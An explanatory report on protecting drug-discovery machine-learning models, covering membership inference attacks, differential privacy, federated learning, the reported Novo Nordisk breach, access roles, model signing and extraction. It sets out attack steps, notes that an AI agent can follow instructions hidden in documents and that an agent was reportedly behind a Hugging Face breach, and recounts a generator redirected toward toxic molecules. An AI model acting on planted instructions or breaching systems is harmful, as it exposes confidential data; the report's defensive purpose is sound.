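In training, a model learns general patterns, such as which chemical groups often damage the liver, but it also fits peculiarities of individual examples, which is called overfitting. An overfitted model is usually more confident about examples it trained on than about new ones, and an attacker can measure the difference. Unusual examples are the most exposed, because a model can predict an ordinary compound's properties from many similar compounds but may have to memorise a compound that resembles no others.

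Drug companies treat their early laboratory results as trade secrets because patents do not yet protect most of them, as Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022) explain in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*. A competitor who learned that a compound was in System B's training data would know that one of two companies had tested it for liver damage and so was probably interested in it.

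If a model was trained only on trial records from people with a certain cancer, anyone who shows that a person's record was in the training data also learns that person's diagnosis. Other attacks target whole groups of patients. *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (2026) describes one meant to identify which of several public patient cohorts the developers of a clinical prediction model had used.

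### How a membership inference attack works

Membership inference answers a yes-or-no question about a record the attacker already has. In the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), one of the two strongest methods, an attacker interested in one compound would take five steps:

1. Collect compounds similar to those the target model probably learned from, with their labels.
2. Train several imitations of the target, called shadow models, on random subsets. Some subsets include the compound of interest and others do not.
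3. Submit the compound to every shadow model and record the confidence in its correct label. Fit one bell curve to the results from models that trained on the compound, and another to the rest.
4. Submit the compound to the target model.
5. Calculate how much more likely the target's confidence is under the first curve than under the second. If the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, conclude that the compound was in the training data.

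Suppose the shadow models that trained on a compound have an average confidence score of 3.5, and the others average 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. The scores are log-odds, so these averages correspond to confidence of about 97% and 82%. If System B scores 3.2, that score is about 270 times as likely under the curve for models that trained on the compound as under the curve for models that didn't.

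The robust membership inference attack (RMIA) reuses the shadow models. It divides the target model's confidence about the compound by the shadow models' average confidence, and does the same for many random compounds. The attack's score is the share of random compounds whose ratio is lower than the first compound's ratio by at least a set factor.

The threshold determines the attack's true-positive rate (TPR), which is the share of training compounds it correctly flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR), which is the share of other compounds it wrongly flags. Researchers usually report the TPR at a very low FPR, because an attacker gains most from claims that are nearly certain. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) adds that this measure fits the EU's data protection law, under which the test is whether someone is "reasonably likely"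 to single out a person. A team that trains on patient data should therefore report the TPR at a very low FPR rather than an average accuracy.

### Attacks on models of molecules

Krüger, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *Publishing neural networks in drug discovery might compromise training data privacy*, ran both attacks on models much like System B. They used four public datasets, which recorded whether a molecule enters the brain (859 training molecules), causes mutations (3,264), binds to a certain enzyme (48,837) or blocks a potassium channel in the heart (137,853). They trained models on six representations of each molecule and repeated every experiment 20 times. The attacker saw only the models' output scores, as a customer of a web service might. The models already used three standard methods to reduce overfitting.

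When the threshold was strict enough that the attacks made no false claims, they typically found 1% to 3% of the molecules in the brain dataset, or 9 to 26 of 859. Guessing would have found two. In one representative model, LiRA found 23 molecules with no false claims and 100 when the researchers accepted 10 false claims. LiRA and RMIA together found 53 with no false claims, because they often identified different molecules.

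Detection rates fell as the datasets grew. On each of the two larger datasets, only one of the attacks did better than guessing. The enzyme dataset is almost as large as System B's dataset of 50,000 compounds, so the average System B compound would probably be hard to detect.

Some kinds of molecules were much easier to detect than the average suggests. Of the 23 molecules that LiRA found, 21 belonged to the rarer class, which could not enter the brain. In the two larger datasets, the detection rate for the rarer class was up to 20 times the overall rate for some representations. The rarer class in a screening dataset usually contains the active compounds, which a company most wants to hide. Detected molecules also tended to be less similar to the rest of the training data. If System B's partner works on an unusual family of compounds, its 10,000 compounds could be easier to detect than the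 company's own 40,000.

Leakage also varied with how molecules were represented. Five of the six representations described a molecule as a text string or as a fingerprint, a list of numbers that records which fragments the molecule contains. The sixth was a graph of atoms and bonds, which Krüger and colleagues paired with a network that passes information between neighbouring atoms. These graph models leaked least on every dataset. Their median detection rate was on average 66% lower than that of the other models, and on the two larger datasets the attacks did no better than guessing. The graph models were also among the most accurate. The experiment always changed the representation and the type of network together, so it does not show which reduced the leakage, but System B's developers can adopt both if they decide before training.

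The attacker in these experiments trained shadow models on molecules from the same dataset as the target model's training data. A real attacker might lack this advantage, because a company's private molecules may be quite unlike any that a competitor owns. Krüger and colleagues also tested only models that sort molecules into two classes, so the results may not apply to models that predict a quantity.

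Later studies have looked at models that generate chemical descriptions or DNA. *Membership Inference Risks in Quantized Models* (2025) examined quantised language models that describe molecules or generate them from descriptions. Quantisation stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. The paper proposed a privacy measure that ranked the quantised models in the same order as actual attacks did, so a team could use it to compare versions before running full attacks.

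A generative model can also output a training record that the attacker never had. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*, tested Evo 2, a model that continues a DNA sequence from a short opening. They gave it openings of 300 or 500 base pairs (the "letters" of DNA), requested up to 30 continuations of each, and grouped the continuations that closely agreed. Of 888 groups, 85 matched at least 500 base pairs of training data.

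Related organisms share long stretches of DNA, so a match may not come from memorisation. Mao and colleagues kept only matches to a single training record, which left 22 cases. Eleven remained after they excluded cases with a 99% identical relative in the collection that supplied the openings, and four remained when they lowered the threshold to 98%. Evo 2's training data is public, so the experiment exposed no secrets, but a company that trained such a model on its own confidential sequences would risk exposing them.

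### What an attacker could learn from System B

Suppose an attacker tests one million compounds against System B, including all 50,000 from the training data. If the attack has a true-positive rate of 1% and a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it flags 500 of the training compounds and about 95 of the other 950,000. The attacker misses 99% of the training data, but 84% of the flagged compounds (500 of 595) are in it. If every training compound were equally likely to be flagged, about 100 of the 500 would belong to the partner.

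The least realistic assumption is that the attacker's list includes every training compound. Unpublished compounds do not appear in public catalogues, and an attacker who could list them all would already have most of the secret. If the list included only 500 training compounds, the same attack would flag five of them and about 100 compounds that were not in the training data, so only about 5% of the flagged compounds would be training compounds.

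A targeted attack is more worrying. At these error rates, the attack is 100 times as likely to flag a compound that was in the training data as one that wasn't. If a competitor already thought there was a 10% chance that the partner was working on a particular compound, a positive result would raise that to about 92%. For a compound picked at random from a catalogue, with a prior chance of one in 10,000, the same result would raise the chance to only about 1%.

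Some researchers think the threat is exaggerated. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, defined the conditions under which membership inference would be a genuine threat and assessed representative attacks by those conditions. They concluded that the attacks are weak under realistic conditions, and that developers who use them to measure privacy may sacrifice accuracy for unnecessary protection. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) also stresses that releasing a model differs fundamentally from releasing its training data, because an attacker still has to infer the data from the model.

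That criticism is convincing for broad searches of System B, but less so for a scientist who has moved to a competitor and remembers a few promising compounds. The company should therefore test the compounds that it and its partner most want to hide, and report those results separately. Krüger and colleagues have published software that runs both attacks on a company's own data. Risk also varies between patients, according to work by Knolle and colleagues that Mao and colleagues cite, so tests of a trial model should report results separately for the patients most at risk.

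### Limiting data, outputs and access

Data minimisation means leaving out whatever the model does not need. A trial dataset rarely needs exact birth dates, for example. Pseudonymisation replaces names with codes and stores the key separately. Inspectors may need the key to trace a result back to a patient's record, so somebody has to keep it and protect it. Both measures are inexpensive and limit the damage if someone copies the files, but they do little against membership inference, because an attacker can match the values that remain.

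Pseudonymisation is weaker still in chemistry, where a compound's structure identifies it. Companies sometimes exchange fingerprints instead of structures. *Collaborative Drug Discovery* (Pejo, Remeli and colleagues, 2022) assumes that an attacker could turn a fingerprint back into its compound, because earlier researchers had recovered structures from fingerprints with reasonable accuracy.

Leaving a compound out of the training data protects it completely but makes the model less accurate, particularly for similar compounds. The remaining compounds may also become easier to detect, since Krüger and colleagues found more leakage from smaller training sets. A sensible compromise for System B is to exclude only the few dozen compounds that would do the most harm if revealed.

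The company can also restrict what the model returns. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* describes cutting off or rounding the scores, which hides the small differences in confidence that the attacks measure. System B could report "low", "medium" or "high" risk. Chemists could not then rank two compounds in the same band, and they would not be warned when a compound was close to the boundary. Researchers have built attacks that need only the predicted label, so rounding makes an attack harder but does not prevent it.

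Withholding the model from outsiders removes most potential attackers, though employees and contractors can still attack it. The company gives up outside scrutiny and any income from a prediction service, and the partner may want access in return for its data. Publishing the model only as a web service still exposes it to outsiders, because the attacks that Krüger and colleagues used need only its answers.

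If two organisations have to work on the same data, they can use a secure computing environment. Approved analysts log in to a closed system, run their training there and take nothing out until a reviewer has checked it. This slows the work, and the company has to pay for reviewers and computers. Some environments also use processors that keep data encrypted in memory, so the cloud provider cannot read it. These controls do not change what the finished model reveals, so the reviewer should attack the model before releasing it. SACRO-ML, which *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) cites, is a software package for releasing models safely from such environments.

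### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only one of these choices that gives a mathematical guarantee about the finished model. It limits how much any one record can change the result of training. Let *M* be a training method that includes some randomness, and let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one record. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

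Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

The number ε (epsilon) limits how far the two probabilities may differ, and a smaller ε means more privacy. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let *D* contain a certain compound and *D′* be the same dataset without it. Let *S* be all the trained models that would lead the attacker to flag the compound as a member. Then Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] is the chance of flagging it when it was in the training data, which is the true-positive rate. Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] is the chance of flagging it when it was not, which is the false-positive rate. Substituting these into the definition gives

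TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

The table applies this limit to the million-compound attack on System B, with the false-positive rate at 0.01% and δ small enough to ignore.

| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate | Most training compounds found, of 50,000 | Share of claims that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 14 | 13% |
| 2 | 0.07% | 37 | 28% |
| 4 | 0.55% | 273 | 74% |
| 8 | 30% | 14,905 | 99% |

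The limit loosens quickly as ε grows because ε is an exponent. At ε = 1 the attack would be nearly useless, but at ε = 8 the guarantee would allow an attacker to find almost a third of the training data. The attack in the earlier example, which had a true-positive rate of 1%, would be impossible at any ε below about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100.

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing the training algorithm. At each step, the algorithm calculates how each example in a small batch would change the model's weights. It shrinks any change above a set size, adds the changes together and adds random noise before updating the weights. The size limit prevents one unusual compound from having a large effect, and the noise hides the remaining effect. Software tracks the total privacy loss, ε, as training proceeds.

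The noise lowers accuracy because it also obscures real patterns, and accuracy falls most on rare examples because few others support the same pattern. For System B, these rare examples may be the toxic compounds that chemists most need it to recognise. Pejo and colleagues tried differential privacy on models that predict how compounds act on biological targets and found an "intolerable accuracy drop". They also tried thresholding the model's parameters, which reduced leakage with little loss of accuracy but gave no formal privacy guarantee.

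A stated ε can be misleading for two reasons. First, the guarantee usually covers one record, but a secret often spans many. If the partner supplied 50 close variants of one compound, ε = 1 for each allows up to ε = 50 for the family, which is practically no protection. For the same reason, a trial model needs a guarantee for each patient, not each visit. Second, ε adds up each time the model is retrained. If the company retrained System B every year for five years at ε = 1 and an attacker kept answers from every version, the total could reach 5, and the highest possible true-positive rate would rise from 0.03% to about 1.5%.

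In practice a model can be much safer than its ε suggests. The limit set by ε must hold for the most exposed record in any possible dataset, and against an attacker who knows every other record. The usual calculation also assumes the attacker sees every update during training. A real attacker sees rounded answers from the final model and has to guess what the rest of the training data looked like. Krüger and colleagues' models had no differential privacy, so there was no guaranteed limit on how many molecules an attacker could find, yet the attacks usually found a few per cent at most.

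That gap is a reason to consider ε = 8 if smaller values ruin the model, since even weak noise may defeat the attacks in current use. It does not justify a privacy promise to a partner, because a better attack may appear later. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) points out that the standard shadow-model attack had already been found to underestimate leakage substantially. Differential privacy has another limit with generative models. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that a bound on membership inference does not by itself stop a model from producing a memorised passage, since the model could have learned the same text from another source.

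### How ten drug companies trained a model together

Federated learning trains a shared model in rounds. In each round, every participant calculates an update from its own data and sends the update, but not the data, to a central server. The server combines the updates and sends the updated model back to the participants.

MELLODDY, a European public-private project, was the first to do this at industrial scale in drug discovery. Its ten drug companies trained on more than 2.6 billion measurements of over 21 million molecules, according to *MELLODDY* (2022). Each company prepared its data on its own premises with shared software, removed the chemical structures and the names of the laboratory tests, and put only fingerprints, results and a few technical fields on the platform.

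All ten companies trained the model's trunk, which converts a fingerprint into useful features, and each company trained its own head, which turns those features into predictions for its own tests. Each head stayed with its company, because even a list of a company's tests would reveal its research interests. Pejo and colleagues give an example in which the trunk has 192 million parameters, and each company would send and receive all of them in every round.

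Although the companies kept their data in-house, their model updates could still reveal information about it. Pejo and colleagues designed a membership inference attack that was right more than 90% of the time when they ran it on a single company's update. MELLODDY therefore used secure aggregation, in which companies disguise their updates with random numbers that cancel out in the total. For example, one company adds 7 to its value and another subtracts 7 from its own, which hides both values but leaves their sum unchanged. The companies also added a mask that only they could remove, so the server could not read even the total.

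A participant could still discover that some company had trained on a certain compound, but not which one. That protection fails if membership changes. If one company leaves and the traces of a compound disappear from the next total, the compound probably belonged to that company. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest contracts that allow companies to join or leave only in groups.

Secure aggregation would not help System B's two owners, because either could subtract its own update from the total and obtain the other's. They could still use federated learning to avoid copying files, but they would need differential privacy or a trusted third party to protect the updates.

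MELLODDY also used conventional security measures. Each company had its own cloud account and cut its data store off from the internet before uploading anything. An outside firm audited the platform, every company's security experts reviewed the findings, and at least three companies had to review any later change to the code. The project's risk analysis left out poisoning, on the grounds that a company that corrupted the shared model would damage its own predictions most. That reasoning does not apply to an intruder who takes over a participant's account and has no use for the model. Secure aggregation would also make a poisoned update harder to trace.

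The measured gains were small. Oldenhof and colleagues report typical improvements of 4% in classifying compounds as active or inactive and 2% in estimating the strength of their effects, both measured as a share of the gap to a perfect score. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts the companies' own models at 0.6 to 0.8 on the classification measure, where 1 is perfect. A model scoring 0.70 would therefore gain 4% of the remaining 0.30 and reach 0.712. The range of molecules for which the models could make confident predictions grew by about 10%.

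Gains were larger for tests of safety and of how the body handles a drug, so a toxicity predictor like System B is more likely to benefit. The computing for the third year's runs cost $1.19 million. The companies also had to stay connected throughout each run, and engineers had to fix faults on computers they could not access.

### Joint training since MELLODDY

In the largest successor project, five companies (AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda) jointly fine-tuned OpenFold3, a public model that predicts the shape of a protein with a drug molecule attached. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reported the partnership in October 2025. Apheris, which runs the partnership, describes the method in *A new operational standard for industrial federation*. Each company trained the model inside its own network on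 16 high-end processors for about a month and allowed only outbound connections. A server combined the companies' updates after every ten training steps.

The companies trained the model on 20,167 private structures and tested it on 1,056 others. The share of drug molecules placed correctly rose from 28.9% to 46.8%, and the share of high-quality predictions of the contact between drug and protein rose from 35.6% to 52.1%, according to Apheris. These gains look far larger than MELLODDY's, but they are measured against a public model, whereas MELLODDY compared its results with models that each company had trained on its own data. The jointly trained model also beat every version fine-tuned on one company's structures, Apheris reports in *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*.

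Four companies have since begun a second project, AISB Bind, to predict how tightly small molecules bind to proteins. Its data includes screening results. The few active compounds in those results are the most valuable and, according to Krüger and colleagues, the easiest to detect. Another group has applied federated learning to biologics, medicines made from living cells. A law firm acted as an independent broker, collecting information from the companies and producing anonymised analyses, according to Faegre Drinker's *FAITE Assisted in Leveraging Federated Learning to Develop Predictive Models* (2026).

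Researchers are also trying to hide the model itself. In *HE-OFT* (2026), participants exchange encrypted updates once, nobody holds the finished model in readable form, and users receive only a label. However, cryptographic defences often impose heavy overhead, according to *Key-Embedded Privacy for Decentralized AI in Biomedical Omics* (2026).

Apheris says its tests with machine-learning attacks confirm that the trained models do not leak sensitive information. Such tests can show only that the attacks tried have failed, and those may not have included attacks by a dishonest participant. *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering* found that one participant could tamper with selected weights to make a shared language model reveal more about the others' data, without the server's help. The best version of the attack reconstructed up to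 71% of the private data. Before joining a federation, a drug company should ask which attacks the operator ran, whether any involved a dishonest participant, and what true-positive rate they reached on the company's own rarest compounds.

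## How to control access to code, weights and model endpoints

Membership inference extracts secrets from a model's answers one compound or patient at a time, but an intruder with access to a company's code and model repositories can copy the weights and training data outright. An extortion group claims to have done this in 2026 at Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic and Wegovy.

### The Novo Nordisk breach

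On 11 June 2026, Novo Nordisk (2026) announced that someone had gained unauthorised access to a limited number of its internal IT systems and copied non-public data, including personal data. The company took some systems offline, but its core operations kept running. In a separate notice, it told trial participants that the data could include random patient codes, sex, year of birth, biomarkers, health information and lifestyle factors such as smoking. The intruder did not reach the records linking the codes to names, so pseudonymisation limited the harm. DataBreaches.net's *FulcrumSec Leaks Novo Nordisk Data After $25M Demand Goes Unpaid* warns that someone could still identify participants by obtaining those records later or combining the copied data with other datasets.

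Most of the remaining details come from the attackers. A group called FulcrumSec contacted DataBreaches.net on 13 June and said it had been in the company's systems since March. It said it had found a personal access token for GitHub, a service that stores source code, in the JavaScript of an obscure company web page. Such a token lets a program log in as a particular user. Anyone can read a page's JavaScript, because the site sends it to every visitor's browser. The group said it used the token to copy code, found more credentials in that code, and repeated the process from system to system.

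Accounts of the entry point differ slightly. The HIPAA Journal's *Hackers Claim Responsibility for Novo Nordisk Cyberattack* (2026) reports that the group claimed to have found two secrets on two unrelated sites: the GitHub token and a credential for a store of packaged software on Microsoft's Azure cloud. *What the Coverage Is Getting Wrong*, by the security firm CybelAngel, traces both secrets to development sites but identifies the second as a token for Azure DevOps, a different service.

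FulcrumSec claims to have taken about 1.3 terabytes from Novo Nordisk, including 4,750 code repositories and the structures of more than 41,000 compounds. Information Age reports that 1.06 terabytes of this was allegedly 33 trained models and 75 datasets from the company's Hugging Face accounts. The group demanded $25 million and, when the company did not pay, published 264 gigabytes, including three models as samples. It later claimed to have released 30 models and 70 datasets, according to Paubox. *FulcrumSec Targets Novo Nordisk, Leaks Clinical and Research Data* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the company had neither confirmed nor denied the claims about AI as of mid-June.

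The group's statements about detection are harder to assess. It said that Novo Nordisk noticed its activity in GitHub after about two weeks, but also that the first GitHub credentials worked for "a month or so". Both could be true if the company was slow to cancel the credentials. The group also said it found other working credentials weeks after the company cancelled the first token. Extortionists benefit from making a victim look careless, and DataBreaches.net could not check the account because the company declined to comment further.

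The claimed method is plausible, since Lawfare lists exposed credentials among the ways FulcrumSec usually gains access. The software company Grafana Labs disclosed in May 2026 that attackers had used a leaked GitHub token to download some of its source code, according to ThaiCERT's *Grafana Discloses Security Breach After Attackers Used Leaked GitHub Token* (2026). On 4 December, Roche said it had activated its incident response after reports of "a potential cybersecurity incident", and a group calling itself Inception claimed to hold about 169 gigabytes of Roche's data, according to pharmaphorum's *Roche hit by cyberattack, with hackers seeking ransom* (2026).

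### Design decisions that would have limited the damage

If FulcrumSec's account is broadly right, ordinary design decisions could have stopped or limited each step of the attack, which required neither a flaw in a model nor a new technique.

| Claimed step | Design decision | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| A token in a public web page opened the code store | No long-lived tokens: each expires within an hour and opens one repository | The token would have expired before anyone found it |
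| The copied code contained credentials for other systems | Secrets kept out of code | The group would have had the code, but no route onwards |
| Secrets on development sites led to valuable research data | Separate accounts for development and production | The secrets would have opened only test systems holding invented data |
| The group used the company's Hugging Face accounts unnoticed | Logged access to the model registry, with someone assigned to review the log | A reviewer could have seen an unfamiliar computer downloading models |
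| The group copied 1.3 terabytes | Alerts on bulk copying | Staff could have blocked the account after the first few dozen repositories |

A company needs a secrets manager to keep passwords and keys out of its code. This separate service stores them and releases each one only to an approved program. When System B's training job starts, it proves its identity to the cloud platform and receives a database password that expires when the run ends, so nobody has to write the password into a file. A secret in a web page can't be hidden from the page's users, so any request that needs one should go through a server that holds it.

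The company should also scan code for secrets whenever a developer saves a change, and again before it publishes a web page. Scanners are good at spotting tokens in a known format but often miss ordinary weak passwords. If a scanner finds a secret, someone has to cancel it as well as delete it from the current code, because a repository keeps every earlier version. After a theft of code, staff have to cancel every secret in every repository the thief could open, which they can only do quickly if they already have a list.

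Alerts on copying should count compounds, models and repositories instead of bytes, because valuable data can be stolen without much traffic. If FulcrumSec took 1.3 terabytes over two and a half months, it copied an average of about 17 gigabytes a day, or 1.6 megabits a second, which is less than a high-definition film stream uses. The most valuable data may be smaller still. Written as text strings of about 50 characters each, 41,000 chemical structures take up about 2 megabytes and would fit in an email. Copying 4,750 repositories in 75 days, however, means an average of 63 a day, far more than most developers would open.

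Separate accounts matter most between the research network and the factory. FulcrumSec also claimed to hold data about software and machinery at Novo Nordisk's production sites, but said it would not publish the data because that could endanger manufacturing or patients. A company should not have to rely on extortionists to withhold such data. No credential in System A's training code should work on the inspection computer.

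### Finding every copy of the weights

A team deciding who can access a model should first list every copy of its weights, because restricting access to one copy doesn't protect the others. System B's weights would be in the model registry, which stores each version with its records, and on the server that makes predictions. They would also be in backups, in packaged software, on test machines and possibly on a data scientist's laptop.

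Training can leave many copies of a model's weights. If the training program saves the weights after each of 50 passes through the data, two training runs leave 100 copies, and the later ones in each run may be almost as accurate as the released model. The team should delete these copies once it has approved a release, except any it must keep as records. Training logs need protection too, because a competitor could learn from them which settings worked. Paganini reports that FulcrumSec's inventory included complete logs of 113 training runs and a 16.7-gigabyte model file.

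*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 distinct ways to attack the security of model weights. It recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access to them. The report is written for companies that build the largest AI models. Some of its measures against state attackers would be excessive for a model that inspects vials, but any drug company can afford to centralise its copies.

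Even if a company protects its own accounts perfectly, it could still lose a model through an outside host. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the intruder reached some internal databases and service credentials, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). To reduce this risk, the company can store the model on its own servers, or encrypt the file before uploading it and keep the key. Encryption also protects backups, but the prediction server has to decrypt the weights to use them, so an intruder with full control of that server could probably copy them.

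The company cannot undo a theft of weights. A thief who has System B's weights will still have them after the company changes every password, and can run membership inference on them with no limit on queries.

### Roles, duties and draft Annex 11

Once the team knows where the weights are, it can decide who needs to do what with them. In System A, operators start and stop the line, clear faults and run the check with defective vials before each batch, but they cannot change the rejection threshold. Data scientists train models but have no account on the factory network. The quality unit approves a release, and an automation engineer installs it. The camera software is also a user of the system, with permission only to send images.

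These roles extend the separation of duties to model release, so someone who stole a data scientist's password could train a bad model but not release it. The separation fails if one administrator can assign any role, including to themselves. A second person should therefore approve role changes, and the system should send its logs to a store that the administrator cannot edit. The company also needs a sealed emergency account for failures outside working hours, with an alert whenever someone uses it and a review the next day.

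The July 2025 draft of Annex 11 provides a good basis for human roles. It says each user should have a unique, personal account. Users who carry out GMP work should not have administrator privileges, and nobody should have more access than their job requires. Companies should change or remove access promptly when people move or leave, and managers should regularly confirm that their staff still need the access they have. People who log in to critical systems from outside a controlled perimeter should use multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password.

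System B is a research tool, so these rules would not bind it. Its owner could adopt them, but would need to change the rule on shared accounts. The draft allows these accounts if they are read-only, because read-only users cannot damage data integrity. System B's main risk is theft, so a shared read-only account would be one of the most dangerous in the system. Ten people could read the partner's compounds through it, and the log would not show which of them had copied the structures.

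The draft is also written with human users in mind and contains little about service accounts, which programs use to log in to other programs. Staff reviews and resignations, which can prompt a company to remove a person's access, don't apply to these accounts. A service account also can't enter a code from a phone, so multifactor authentication would probably not have stopped the entry that FulcrumSec describes. Stolen session cookies, the files that keep a person logged in to a website, can also bypass multifactor authentication. Paganini cites a search of criminal data logs that found 2,932 such cookies linked to Novo Nordisk, but doesn't show that anyone used them in this breach.

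Each service account should therefore have a named human owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date, and should work only from the computers that need it. The regular access review should cover it, and if its owner leaves, the account should stop working on a set date unless someone else takes it over. The draft's access log records when a user logs in and out. That is of little use for a program that stays connected for months, so the system should log each request.

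An AI agent acts for a person but works at the speed of a program, and it can follow instructions hidden in a document. If it borrows a chemist's account, no one can tell from the log which actions were the chemist's. An agent should have its own identity and be limited to actions that both its role and the chemist's role allow. If the agent's role doesn't allow it to export training data, a hidden instruction to do so would then fail, even if the chemist is entitled to read the data.

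Agents should not approve anything on a person's behalf. Suppose one agent trains a model for a data scientist and another approves it for a quality reviewer. The records would show two roles, but if the same language model runs both agents, one hidden instruction might mislead both.

The table applies these rules to System B. The limit of 200 compounds a day is illustrative.

| Role | Training data | Weights | Predictions | Other permissions |
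|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemist | None | None | 200 compounds a day, as low, medium or high risk | Sees own past queries |
| Data scientist | Reads company compounds; uses the partner's only through approved training runs | Tests new versions, but cannot download them | Exact scores on test compounds | Proposes a release |
| Data manager | Adds and corrects records | None | None | Cannot start training |
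| Lead toxicologist | Compares labels with laboratory results | None | Exact scores, with a recorded reason | Approves larger batches of queries |
| Quality reviewer | Reads samples and signs datasets | Signs approved versions | Test results only | Reads all logs |
| Administrator | None in readable form | None in readable form | None | Manages accounts, with a second person's approval |
| Partner's representative | Reads the partner's compounds | None | As the contract allows | Reads the log of access to those compounds |
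| Training service | Reads signed datasets during a run | Writes new versions | None | Access expires with the run |
| Prediction service | None | Reads the current signed version | Answers permitted queries | Cannot connect to the internet |
| Chemist's AI agent | None | None | Shares the chemist's daily limit | Cannot approve or export |

No one listed in the table can download the weights. This may inconvenience a data scientist investigating a strange prediction, so the company should provide a closed computing environment with good tools. Otherwise staff will look for ways around the rule, and even one unofficial copy on a laptop will defeat it.

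### Signing models and checking them on loading

Signing a model works the same way as signing a dataset. It lets the prediction server reject a file that someone has altered or substituted since approval, but it can't show that the model was sound when the reviewer approved it. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025.

The signature should cover everything that affects the output. If System B's reviewer signed only the weights, an intruder could raise the score at which a compound counts as high risk, and the signature would still be valid. The signed package should therefore include the code that converts a structure into the model's input, the boundaries between risk bands and the identity of the training dataset.

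The security risk from old versions is easy to overlook. Suppose version 3 of System A misses some fine cracks and version 4 fixes this. An intruder could reinstall version 3 without forging anything, because its signature is genuine. The inspection computer must therefore also check that the version is on a signed list of currently approved versions. Staff can then return to an earlier version only if the quality unit puts it back on the list.

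The signing key should be kept in a hardware security module, a device that signs files without revealing the key. But if the training service can request signatures automatically, an intruder who controls that service can still get a valid signature on any model. A person who did not train the model should therefore approve each request, after checking that the file's hash matches the one in the test report.

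An intruder with administrator rights on the inspection computer could also remove the check or replace the public key. Hardware that verifies the computer's software at start-up makes this harder. If both the check and the hardware verification fail, operators could still detect a bad model when they run the defective vials before each batch.

### Model extraction and the endpoint

An endpoint is the address where a running model receives inputs and returns predictions. Only System A's own cameras need to use its endpoint, so it can reject all other requests. System B's endpoint has to accept queries from chemists all day, and each prediction it returns reveals a little about the model.

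How much an answer reveals depends on the model and the form of its output. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that for some simple models, an attacker can calculate the weights exactly. Suppose System B were a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of a compound by a weight and adds the results:

log-odds of toxicity = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₂₀₄₈*x*₂₀₄₈.

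Here the *x* values are the 2,048 ones and zeros of the compound's fingerprint, which the attacker knows. The endpoint returns the probability of toxicity, from which the attacker can calculate the log-odds. Only the 2,048 weights and the constant *b* are unknown. Each query gives one equation, so 2,049 queries with suitably different fingerprints are enough to solve for them. At 200 compounds a day, this would take 11 working days.

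A neural network is usually much harder to solve this way, so an attacker would more often train an imitation on its answers. But attackers can extract parts of even very large models. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes recovering the final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. The attack relied on detailed outputs, and OpenAI and Google changed what their services offered after the researchers warned them.

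Returning less detail makes each query less useful to an attacker. If System B returns only low, medium or high, an answer carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information. Recording 2,049 numbers at a modest precision of 8 bits each takes 16,392 bits, so an attacker would need at least 10,343 queries to recover them all. At 200 a day, that is 52 working days instead of 11. It would probably take longer, because most compounds would fall into the same band and their answers would reveal little. But an attacker may not need every weight, and Tramèr and colleagues also found that attacks could still succeed when a service withheld its confidence scores.

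Query limits similarly delay someone trying to copy the model. If a useful imitation of System B needed 50,000 answers, one account would take 250 working days to collect them, but ten stolen accounts would take 25. The company should therefore also monitor total queries across accounts. It can look for unusually varied queries, since a chemist working on a project tends to submit families of related compounds, while someone copying the model wants variety. Chemists starting new projects also want variety and will trigger false alarms, so a reviewer should talk to the user before blocking the account.

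Both controls also restrict legitimate users. A chemist loses the exact scores and would need 500 working days to screen 100,000 possible compounds under the limit. System B's table therefore lets the lead toxicologist approve larger batches and see exact scores for a recorded reason. If chemists make such requests every day, the limits are too strict, and people will start sharing accounts.

A company could reasonably set looser limits for a model trained on public data, because a competitor could build a similar one without stealing anything. For System B, the partner's 10,000 unpublished compounds justify the inconvenience of stricter limits.

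### Misuse of molecule generators by authorised users

Roles and signatures do little to stop an authorised chemist from asking a molecule generator for something harmful. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022), the best-known warning, describes how researchers at a small drug company made a generator that normally avoided toxic molecules favour them instead, as an exercise for a conference on chemical and biological weapons. Within hours, the generator had proposed thousands of molecules that their models predicted to be highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons.

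The researchers made none of these molecules, and their predicted toxicity may be wrong. Producing a chemical weapon also takes materials, equipment and skill that a generative model does not supply. But the exercise showed that a drug company could create a hazard with tools it already owned. Urbina and colleagues recommended offering models through controlled interfaces, training scientists in ethics and giving them a way to report misuse.

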